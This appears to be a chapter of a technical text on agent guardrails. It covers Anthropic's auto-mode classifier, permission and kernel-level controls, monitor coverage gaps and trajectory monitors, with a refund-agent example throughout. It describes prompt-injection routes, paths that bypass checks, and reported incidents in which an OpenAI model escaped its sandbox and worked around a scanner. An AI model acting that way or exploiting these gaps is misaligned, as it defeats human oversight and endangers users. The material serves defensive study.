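An approval rate can't show how often people approve something dangerous, because most prompts are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

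The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, a later feature in which a classifier replaces the human approver, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
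| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5 percent of those it missed, so some commands may have been hard for both to catch.

People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why people stopped so few at the start.

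The test setting may explain part of this. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted, and they had less reason to recognise the name of an important database. A developer working on a real project might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

The published results also leave out how much harmless work auto mode blocks. A checker that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent, so the 89 percent means little without that figure.

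### Which actions reach the classifier

Auto mode came out in March 2026, first as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic tuned it mainly for two problems seen in internal use. In one, an overeager agent goes beyond what the user wanted, for example by using a password it happened to find. In the other, the agent makes an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared resource it mistook for a test copy. Auto mode is also meant to stop actions caused by prompt injection or by a model pursuing a goal of its own.

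The March design sorted actions into three tiers and applied the classifier only to the third. The last column shows how a shop might apply the same idea to refunds.

| Tier | Actions in Claude Code | What happened | Possible equivalent for refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and anything the user's own rules allowed | The action ran | Looking up the order or the refund policy |
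| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project folder | The action ran | Updating the order record, if the shop can restore the old version |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside services | The classifier decided | Issuing the refund and emailing the customer |

This resembles the lean scheme for counting check runs, except that some side effects also go unchecked. Anthropic reasoned that edits inside a project didn't need to wait for a classifier because developers can review them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

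While auto mode is on, it suspends a user's broad permission rules because they would undermine the third tier. For example, a user who had allowed every Python command while clicking through prompts would have exempted the commands that could do the most damage. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, stay in force. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

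### What the classifier receives

For each action in the third tier, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The application removed the agent's other text and all tool results.

The agent's own text could mislead the classifier if, for example, the agent wrote that the user had implicitly approved a deletion or that a file was certainly its own. Prompt injections usually arrive in tool results, so leaving those out keeps a planted message from reaching the classifier directly. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file, but it still receives the agent's request to send the passwords, which the user never asked for.

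Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Kang and colleagues' airline checker had the same problem when it didn't have the conversation.

The classifier then followed a fixed procedure, comparing the action with more than twenty block rules, looking for an exception, and considering whether the user had authorised the action. The rules covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Authorisation had to be quite explicit. "Can we fix this?" counted as a question rather than permission, and a request to clean up branches (separate lines of work on the same code) did not authorise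 deleting a whole batch of them.

A classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell where a detail came from. Suppose the employee asks the agent to refund the customer for the kettle, and the agent proposes sending $40 to a particular card. The classifier would receive the request and the proposed payment but not the order record, so it couldn't tell whether the card number came from the order or from a planted message. A shop that copied Anthropic's design would therefore still want the fixed rule that compares the card with the one used for the order.

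### Scanning results and checking delegated work

Hiding tool results from the classifier doesn't protect the agent, which has to read them. Auto mode therefore ran a separate scan on file contents, web pages and other tool results before they reached the agent. If the scan detected a likely prompt injection, the agent still received the content, but with a warning to treat it as suspect and return to the user's request. To succeed, an attack had to influence the agent despite this scan and then produce a tool call that the classifier accepted.

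Claude Code can also start subagents to handle part of a job. The classifier ran both when the main agent delegated work to a subagent and when the results came back. Tool guardrails in OpenAI's SDK don't cover these kinds of messages.

The check on delegation was necessary because a subagent treats the main agent's instruction as its user's request. If the main agent decided by itself to delete old branches and delegated the task, the deletion would look fully authorised inside the subagent. The classifier therefore examined the instruction before the subagent received it, while it could still compare the instruction with what the real user had said and block it.

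A subagent with a harmless task might still read something malicious. When the subagent finished, the classifier reviewed everything it had done. If the classifier found a problem, it still delivered the results to the main agent with a warning, but it did not undo any of the subagent's actions.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocked an action, Claude received the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stopped the model and asked the user how to proceed. If there was no user to ask, it ended the run.

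In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The classifier blocked this because the role granted far more than the user had requested. In cases like this, a narrower role would be an obvious alternative.

An agent has fewer alternatives when it issues a refund. If a classifier wrongly blocks the $40 payment to the customer's own card, the agent has no safer card to try and can only repeat the request, ask the employee or leave the customer unpaid.

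### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

The classifier worked in two stages. The first was fast and produced a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Actions it allowed ran, and only the minority it flagged went to a slower second stage, where the same model reasoned through the case before deciding.

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions. The first set had harmless actions from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second had 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later. The third had 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

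| Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the fast stage has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch anything the fast stage let through. In Anthropic's tests, it removed about 95 percent of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses on overeager actions.

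In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might propose a force push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier treated such a request as permission, although it didn't mention overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost.

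The 17 percent miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, about nine of which were missed. Those actions weren't a random sample, since the set contains only actions that somebody noticed. Even if they were, the true rate could reasonably lie between about 9 and 30 percent. The false-alarm figure is based on far more data, but all of it came from people at one company.

### How errors add up over a long run

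Even a low error rate produces errors if a check runs often enough. If each check has the same chance *p* of an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the March error rates.

| Actions checked | Error rate | Chance of at least one error | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless | 0.4% false alarms | 33% | 0.4 |
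| 500 harmless | 0.4% false alarms | 87% | 2 |
| 5 harmful | 17% misses | 61% | 0.85 |

The false alarms in the table would be tolerable in most coding work if each one led only to a single retry, because a run with 500 checked actions would need about two retries. But only about 13 percent of such runs would finish if every false alarm ended the run. It therefore matters both that false alarms are rare and that each one is easy to recover from.

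Misses are different because there is no retry after a harmful action has run. One deleted database may matter more than hundreds of unnecessary retries. The table also doesn't show how likely a run is to contain five harmful actions. Most runs may contain none, and a 17 percent miss rate would not affect those runs.

The classifier's errors are often not independent. If an agent proposes five deletions based on the same vague request to clean up, and the classifier mistakes that request for permission once, it will probably do so again. In the extreme case, where it gets all five right or all five wrong, the chance of any harm is 17 percent, down from 61 percent with independent errors, but each failure lets all five deletions through.

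False alarms also cluster. If they were independent, the chance of three in a row on harmless actions would be about 1 in 16 million, and 20 false alarms would take 5,000 checks on average. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems. For instance, if it has no record that a server belongs to the company, it may block every attempt to send data there. After three blocks in a row, the limit brings in a person who can supply the missing information.

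About 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, contained a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. By the same formula, a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent would also produce a block in about 10 percent of sessions if each had 26 checked actions, all of them harmless. The Gusto figure therefore shows that blocks are fairly rare, but it doesn't establish that they are correct.

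### Anthropic's other tests

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting data from a live database.

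Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves people doing their own work. But users chose their mode, so the two groups may have had different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing.

Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the project. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The classifier also improved on the attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, catching about half of those it had previously missed, though it missed about 2 percent of those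 it had previously caught.

A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence of auto mode's protection than it seems, because attacks on the newest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even without permission checks.

The comparison with OpenAI's Codex better shows what an added check can do. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Codex's automatic review. Trajectory Labs supplied the browser connection for both products, so the test excluded protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of its review feature shortly before Anthropic published the results.

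Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned all of these tests. The outside testers make the results more credible, but Anthropic chose what to commission and publish.

### An independent test and a critic

The main independent evidence is less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for work on software systems. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open how much the agent could change or how much risk it could take. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and the team judged each against a fixed standard of what the user had authorised.

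Auto mode missed 81.0 percent of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8 percent of all actions were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions the classifier did evaluate, it still missed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their result fits Anthropic's own finding that the classifier most often makes mistakes about consent. It also shows that how quickly errors accumulate depends heavily on the work. At a miss rate of 70.3 percent, the chance that at least one of five harmful actions passes is 99.8 percent instead of 61 percent. A shop should expect more errors if its employees write "sort this customer out" than if they state the order and the amount.

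The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in August 2026 that he agreed auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

Willison also described an attack that he didn't think any version of auto mode could stop. A software package's instructions tell the agent to run a download command before the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the program it downloads steals the user's data. Anthropic's current rules block downloading and running outside code by default, but they allow packages that the project already lists. An attacker who gets a malicious package onto that list might therefore get past these rules. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that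 could cause harm.

Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a substitute for careful review. In March, it called the classifier a clear improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every one. In August, after the tester study, it still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. The 13.6 percent figure describes people who approve a stream of mostly harmless commands in someone else's project, which is very different from an employee approving three large refunds a day with the order in front of them.

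### From an option to the default

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. It has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, as *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed in November. Sessions that a program starts without a user present begin in manual mode, where Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve it.

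Anthropic's documentation describes several changes to the March design. By default, the classifier now runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, and also receives the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives a report on whether any exists. Users must also be explicit when they lift a block. For example, permission for a force push counts only if the user says which branch it may overwrite. Most of the March misses came from a mistake about consent that this requirement addresses, but Anthropic hasn't published a new miss rate for the same 52 actions.

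Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block actions that break them. The classifier rereads these limits from the conversation at every check, so a limit may be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule when the limit has to hold.

The stop after repeated blocks is now weaker when no user is present. With a user present, Claude Code still goes back to asking for approval after 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Without one, it used to end the process at that point, but now it refuses the action and lets Claude continue. This avoids losing hours of work to a few false alarms, but also gives a misdirected agent more attempts.

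Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. A user who switches to it may therefore lose some chances to choose between approaches, as well as the permission prompts.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans, not just in Claude Code. Claude Science already had it on by default, letting the agent run code and call outside services without asking each time, according to the product's release notes (Anthropic, 2026). The published tests, however, cover coding, where an edit can usually be undone by going back to an earlier version, which isn't possible with a sent email.

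Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for Claude in Chrome, which operates websites for the user. These are manual approval, automatic approval and no approval, with automatic approval the default in the newer side panel. The guide prohibits purchases and other financial transactions in every mode. For work that involves money, important files or messages sent in the user's name, it advises people to closely review what Claude does or return to manual approval. A refund agent does two of these things in every run, because it pays the customer and sends the email.

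## Which of an agent's actions a check can reach

Paying a customer and sending an email are separate tool calls, so an application can check each one before it happens. Other actions have no tool call of their own. If an agent asks to run a script, the application handles one request, but the script may then write ten files and contact three websites. A check at every tool call can therefore miss some of what an agent does.

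In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) studied how much is missed by controls, which are products that check an agent's actions while it runs. They listed the ways an agent's action can reach its effect and worked out which of them a control can check from each of eight positions. They then built a test framework, also called guardscope, to compare some of their predictions with what happens on a real machine.

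### Fifteen action paths

An action path is the route a single action takes from the model's decision to its effect. In NVIDIA's scale, a path is instead a whole sequence of steps. Toyoda and colleagues group 15 action paths into nine families. In the table, a tool server is a separate program that provides tools to an agent, often through MCP.

| Family | Action path | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
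| Inside the application | A tool that changes only the application's memory | Adding up the items to refund |
| | The application itself opens a file or a connection | Saving a copy of the receipt |
| Other programs | A program that finishes within the tool call | A script that turns the day's orders into a spreadsheet |
| | A program that keeps running afterwards | A script that watches a folder for new complaints |
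| Network access | A direct connection to another computer | A script that reads the courier's website |
| | A connection through a helper on the same machine | A script that asks a local program to update the stock list |
| Remote tool server | A tool call over the web | Asking the payment provider's server for a refund |
| Local tool server | A tool call to a program that the application started | Looking up an order in a small database program |
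| | A tool call over another local connection | Looking up an order in a program that was already running |
| Nested call | A tool that calls a tool server itself | A "settle complaint" tool that calls the payment server |
| Delegation | Work passed to another agent | The manager agent asks the records agent for the order |
| Deferred work | A job left with a scheduler | A reminder email set for tomorrow morning |
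| Outside tool calls | The application acts on the model's text directly | Saving a draft reply as a file |
| | A request to a tool server that is not a tool call | Fetching a letter template |
| | A request from a tool server to the application | The payment server asks the employee for a missing detail |

Small differences can determine whether a check reaches an action. A check on the request to run a script covers a script that finishes within the tool call. If the script keeps running for hours after the call returns, nothing checks its later operations, because they involve no new request.

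The list may be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues drew it up in discussion with two AI models, and each side proposed paths and reviewed the other's.

### Eight places for a control

The first of the eight placements has no control. The next three use a gateway, a program on the connection between the application and its tool servers. The simplest gateway handles only tool calls over the web. A stricter set-up also blocks all network access that bypasses the gateway, and the strictest also sends calls to local tool servers through it.

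Three more placements are inside the application: its own permission system, like the one in Claude Code; a permission system combined with a gateway; and a policy engine, which applies written rules to each tool call. The last placement is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs have to go through to open files, start other programs or use the network.

For each placement, an action path has one of three basic outcomes:

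- A path is checked if the action passes through the control, which can then allow or deny it.
- It is bypassed if the action takes effect without passing through the control.
- It is prevented if something other than the control's policy blocks it. For example, if the machine has no open network access, a script cannot reach the courier's website, whatever its purpose.

Some outcomes also depend on the set-up. For instance, a gateway can check a nested call only if the outer tool sends the inner call through the gateway. The following totals are for the outcomes that Toyoda and colleagues derived.

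| Placement | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for web tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| The same, with other network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers included | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system and gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine in the application | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
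| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Five paths bypass every check placed below the kernel, even when those checks are combined: operations by the application itself, connections through a local helper, scheduled jobs, programs that keep running, and requests from a tool server. A kernel check cannot cover a tool that changes only the application's memory, but a permission system can.

These totals come from analysis, and some may not fit every product. Toyoda and colleagues say a permission system cannot check operations by the application itself, and they give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example. But Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that permission rules apply to those tools and that Claude Code evaluates the rules before any tool runs. So Claude Code's permission system can at least check the request.

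The totals also count kinds of path, not actions. If all six tools in the refund workflow were on the payment provider's web server, and the agent could not run programs, the simplest gateway would check every tool call even though it covers only one path in 15. A shop therefore needs to know which paths its own agent can use. However, Toyoda and colleagues surveyed products, largely from documentation, and found that most use placements that cover few paths.

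### Testing a control's own account

A control can log only the actions that reach it. If its log contains no forbidden actions, the agent may have behaved well, or its forbidden actions may have bypassed the control. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the company's Agent Governance Toolkit logs what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. This toolkit supplied the main gateway in the guardscope tests.

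Guardscope therefore compares each control's log with a separate record from the kernel. The record comes from a sensor that uses eBPF, a technology for running small, verified programs inside the kernel. The test has four stages:

1. The framework tries an action that the policy must deny. It continues only if the control blocks the action and logs the denial, since a control that had not finished starting would look as if it had poor coverage.
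2. It runs a fixed set of actions and collects the control's log.
3. It matches that log with the kernel's record. An effect with no matching decision counts as bypassed.
4. It verifies the denials. If the log says that the control denied an action, the kernel's record must contain no trace of the effect.

The kernel's record does not show which tool caused an operation, so when an action leaves nothing in the control's log, the framework relies on a target chosen in advance, such as a file that only one of the test actions touches.

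### Fifteen actions, replayed

The experiment used 15 fixed actions, which covered only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over the web, tool calls to a local server, operations by the application itself, and direct network connections. Seven actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, used the network directly or accessed stored credentials.

The framework replayed these actions through Pi, a real agent application, without a live model. This tested every control on the same actions, but the results don't show how often a working agent would use each path.

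Pi's permission system and Microsoft's gateway together checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect unchecked in every run. The permission system checked the same seven calls by itself, so the gateway only checked some of them a second time.

According to the analysis, a permission system covers programs, but in this test they started unchecked, probably because Pi started them itself, without a request from the model. None of the four paths tested involved a program run at the model's request.

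The kernel control was ActPlane, which other researchers had developed. It checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network action.

This is much weaker than you would expect from 13 paths out of 15. That figure counts the paths a control in the kernel could reach, but an actual control checks an operation only if its developers have written a hook for it. A hook is code that runs when the operation occurs. ActPlane had no hook for the tool calls or that kind of network action. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues mention trying.

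The permission system and gateway checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. Blocking other network access might have stopped the remaining action, since it stopped both direct network actions in a separate test. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, but they did not test this combination.

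### Broader coverage, less detail

A kernel control can reach more actions than a permission system but receives less information about each one. Suppose the agent requests a $40 refund. A permission system can inspect the tool's name, the amount, the card number and the conversation so far. The kernel's record might show only that a program connected to the payment provider's address, so a $4,000 refund to a stranger's card would look the same. The record also includes activity from other programs on the machine, which the control has to filter out.

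*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a semantic gap between an agent's intent and its actions on the system. If a planted instruction leads an agent to run a harmful script, a monitor in the application might record only a successful request to run a script, and a monitor in the kernel might record only a program writing to a file. Neither record is enough to identify the attack.

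The AgentSight system captures the text that passes between an agent and its model, links it to the kernel events that follow, and gives the combined record to a second model. In one test, a web page tricked a coding agent into sending a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. One successful test isn't enough to estimate how often the system would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. AgentSight increased running time by about 3 percent on average.

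Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, measured how well a control detects violations when it examines only the request. They took 38 rules from real software projects, such as running the tests before saving a new version of the code, and created 190 recorded coding sessions. The agent broke the rule in 114 of them. The ActPlane system detected 77.2 percent of these violations, while three controls that work on tool calls detected 34 to 40 percent.

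All the controls did about equally well when the tool call itself broke the rule. They differed on violations inside scripts or behind commands that looked harmless, and the tool-call controls caught almost none of those behind harmless-looking commands. A permission system may therefore "check" a script, in guardscope's sense, without any information about what the script will do.

Writing rules for the kernel is harder, however, because the rules need exact commands and file names. In project files, Zheng, Wu and colleagues found 1,127 instructions that software could enforce by examining files or system activity. Only 26.4 percent included all the details needed to write a rule. Writing rules for the others requires knowledge of the project or the current task, such as which command "run the test suite" refers to.

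ActPlane has an AI agent write the detailed rules, which introduces errors. Overly broad rules caused 17 of ActPlane's 18 false alarms in the 76 harmless sessions. When ActPlane's message identified the broken rule and explained how to comply, the agent complied in 97.7 percent of detected cases, compared with 31.4 percent when the message was only a generic refusal.

The team tested its own system, ActPlane, on sessions that an AI agent had written, and a model judged most of the outcomes. In a separate test on 361 workplace and personal tasks from an existing benchmark, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 tasks that had ended unsafely without it. The other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside another service that its hooks did not cover. ActPlane also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without it.

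### Closing the other routes

Claude Code combines two of these layers. Its permission rules cover all tools, while its sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic warns that a permission rule for a shell command matches the command's text and is not a security boundary around the program. The operating system enforces the sandbox while the command runs, so the limits still apply if the command does more than its name suggests. In guardscope's terms, the sandbox prevents actions rather than checking them, because it doesn't evaluate whether a change to a permitted file is a good idea.

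If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without this extra layer. An organisation can change a setting so that Claude Code refuses to start instead.

Blocking other routes also protects against a developer's mistakes. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which proposes a way to hold an agent's actions until someone approves them, acknowledges that the check misses any tool not connected to it. To prevent this, the paper proposes having the kernel refuse network connections that bypass the check. If the shop then forgot to connect its refund tool, the tool would stop working and an employee would notice, whereas without the kernel's block it would keep paying refunds unchecked.

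*Kairos* (2026) isolates the agent so that everything it sends or receives passes through one monitor. The monitor covers this traffic whichever tool or program the agent uses, as long as the isolation has no gaps.

Even a system's developer may overestimate how many of its actions a check covers. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a checking system built into an experimental operating system, withdraws an earlier claim that all 123 of its paths went through the check. Measurement supported the claim for tool calls, but six paths at the system-call level remained unchecked.

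### Coverage and accuracy

Guardscope measures whether an action reaches a control, not whether the control makes the right decision. The two combine in a simple way:

share of harmful actions stopped = share that reach the check × share of those that the check blocks

In Ji and colleagues' test, Claude Code's auto mode stopped 19.0 percent of the harmful actions and 29.7 percent of those that reached its classifier, so about 64 percent (19.0 ÷ 29.7) must have reached it. A perfect classifier in the same place would have stopped that 64 percent, while one with the same accuracy would have stopped about 30 percent if every harmful action had reached it. Better judgment would have helped more than wider coverage in this test, though neither alone would have stopped all the harmful actions.

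In an extreme case, a control can check every action and block none. Microsoft warns that its toolkit allows every action if the developer has not loaded any policies. A dashboard may still list the agent as "governed", but every refund would be checked and approved, whatever the amount or the card.

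## Harm that shows only across several steps

Loading a policy doesn't prevent harm that builds up over several refunds if the guardrail checks each refund separately. Suppose a shop blocks any refund above $100, and an agent refunds $95 to the same account 50 times. Every refund is within the limit, but together they cost the shop $4,750.

### A running limit on refunds

The shop could add a running limit of $500 per account. The first five refunds come to $475, and the check blocks the sixth because it would bring the total to $570. The application can enforce this rule without a model by storing a total for each account and updating it after every refund.

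The counter has to total refunds across runs and accounts. If it restarts with every run, an agent could pay $475 in each of ten runs and reach $4,750 again. If it counts only by account, one refund to each of 50 accounts would pass. The counter can also raise false alarms. A café that bought six faulty kettles at $95 each is owed $570, so an employee should be able to approve the sixth refund.

A counter works when the shop knows in advance which quantity to limit, but other harmful sequences have no such quantity. Suppose a rule requires each refund to go to the card on the order, and a planted message leads the agent to change that card and then pay the refund. Both calls might pass, since employees do update order records and the refund goes to the card now on the order. The shop could close this gap by checking refunds against the payment provider's record of the original purchase, but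 it can't predict every harmful combination. A model has to read the series of actions to judge whether they serve the employee's purpose.

### Why OpenAI paused a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited, monitored internal trial of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access.

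In one incident, a model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, got out of its sandbox after about an hour and published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it.

In another incident, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. An automated scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then worked around the scanner.

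OpenAI says many safety controls block disallowed actions and ask the user about sensitive ones. It worries that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never approve. The scanner incident supports this only partly, because the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. A check that read those comments might have caught the problem at a single step. Reading the whole sequence matters more when no step contains such comments.

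### OpenAI's monitor of whole trajectories

OpenAI's new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. In the refund workflow, the employee might learn that the agent had changed the card on an order and was about to send the refund to the new card.

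The company had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it also trained its new model to remember them better. It turned the incidents into new evaluations and made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, though the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour. The new safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions", and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity. It gave no percentages or false-alarm rate.

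The "low severity" label also deserves some caution, as the harm was small partly because the model's attempts failed. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it connected to other machines belonging to its user and tried but failed to reach colleagues' machines.

OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had observed no serious circumvention. It described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and was still tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

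### What each design can prevent

A check can evaluate each step alone, evaluate each step together with its history, or review the run after it ends. The table shows how each design handles the 50 refunds, assuming that the check with history detects the pattern at the sixth refund, as the counter does.

| Design | What it can prevent | What it can only report |
|---|---|---|
| Each step alone | One call that is harmful in itself, such as a $4,000 refund | Nothing about the series, since all 50 refunds pass |
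| Each step with its history | The sixth refund and all later ones | The five refunds already paid |
| Review of the finished run | Nothing in this run, though the shop can stop the next one | All 50 refunds |

Only a check that includes the earlier steps can stop a harmful series of steps partway through, but a model that rereads them each time has far more text to process.

Reviewing at intervals is a compromise. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, which covers an October 2026 OpenAI post, a reviewer model checks advanced training runs and internal Codex use at the end of each turn. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart. If the reviewer flags something, another agent reads the available transcripts and reconstructs what happened.

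A late review can still prevent harm that takes hours to develop. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in, though OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the test. In a separate incident in September, the alert system flagged a training run within 15 minutes of the model reaching the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

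Refunds leave less time because an agent that takes ten seconds on each would pay all 50 in just over eight minutes, well before a 30-minute review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring as one measure alongside sandboxing and safeguards that block actions.

### How much history helps

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared monitors with and without history on about 6,200 synthetic records of agents at work. Some records contained prompt injections. In others, the user had split a harmful task into requests that each looked harmless.

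The team allowed each monitor to flag at most 10 percent of harmless runs. It also checked whether the first flag came in time, meaning after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the harm. The table shows results as percentages of harmful runs, with Gemma 4 as the monitoring model.

| What the monitor read and judged | Split-up tasks caught | Split-up tasks flagged in time | Injections caught | Injections flagged in time |
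|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only, judging the agent's action | 78.4 | 33.4 | 81.5 | 62.4 |
| Full history, judging the agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 | 99.7 | 94.9 |
| Full history, judging the intent of the tasks together | 95.6 | 16.6 | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| Quotes that a model picked from the history | 93.2 | 49.5 | 99.5 | 90.0 |

Access to history helped monitors detect both kinds of attack, but only when they judged the right thing. The monitor that judged the overall intent of the tasks flagged at least 63 percent of harmless runs in the injection test, so it never met the 10 percent limit. Those harmless runs also contained planted instructions, which the agent had refused to follow, so a monitor that reacted to the instructions themselves would flag these runs too.

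Showing a monitor more history may not be enough to catch an agent that hides its aim. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026), in which an agent spread a secret task over several batches of code changes. Giving monitors more history did not expose the task, but a monitor that tracked growing suspicion did.

The same Gemma model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the tool results in the benchmark, so real runs may be harder to judge. The team also chose thresholds using the test data. When the thresholds were set beforehand, the share of split-up tasks flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

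### Flags that come too early or too late

Most of the badly timed flags on split-up tasks came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag could prevent the harm if it ended the run. If it only paused the run, as OpenAI's monitor does, the user might find nothing wrong and resume it. For example, an employee alerted as soon as a customer asked for a new card would not yet see any improper action by the agent.

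With most models, monitors that judged actions also flagged 28 to 48 percent of runs in which the agent went on to refuse at the point where the harm would have begun.

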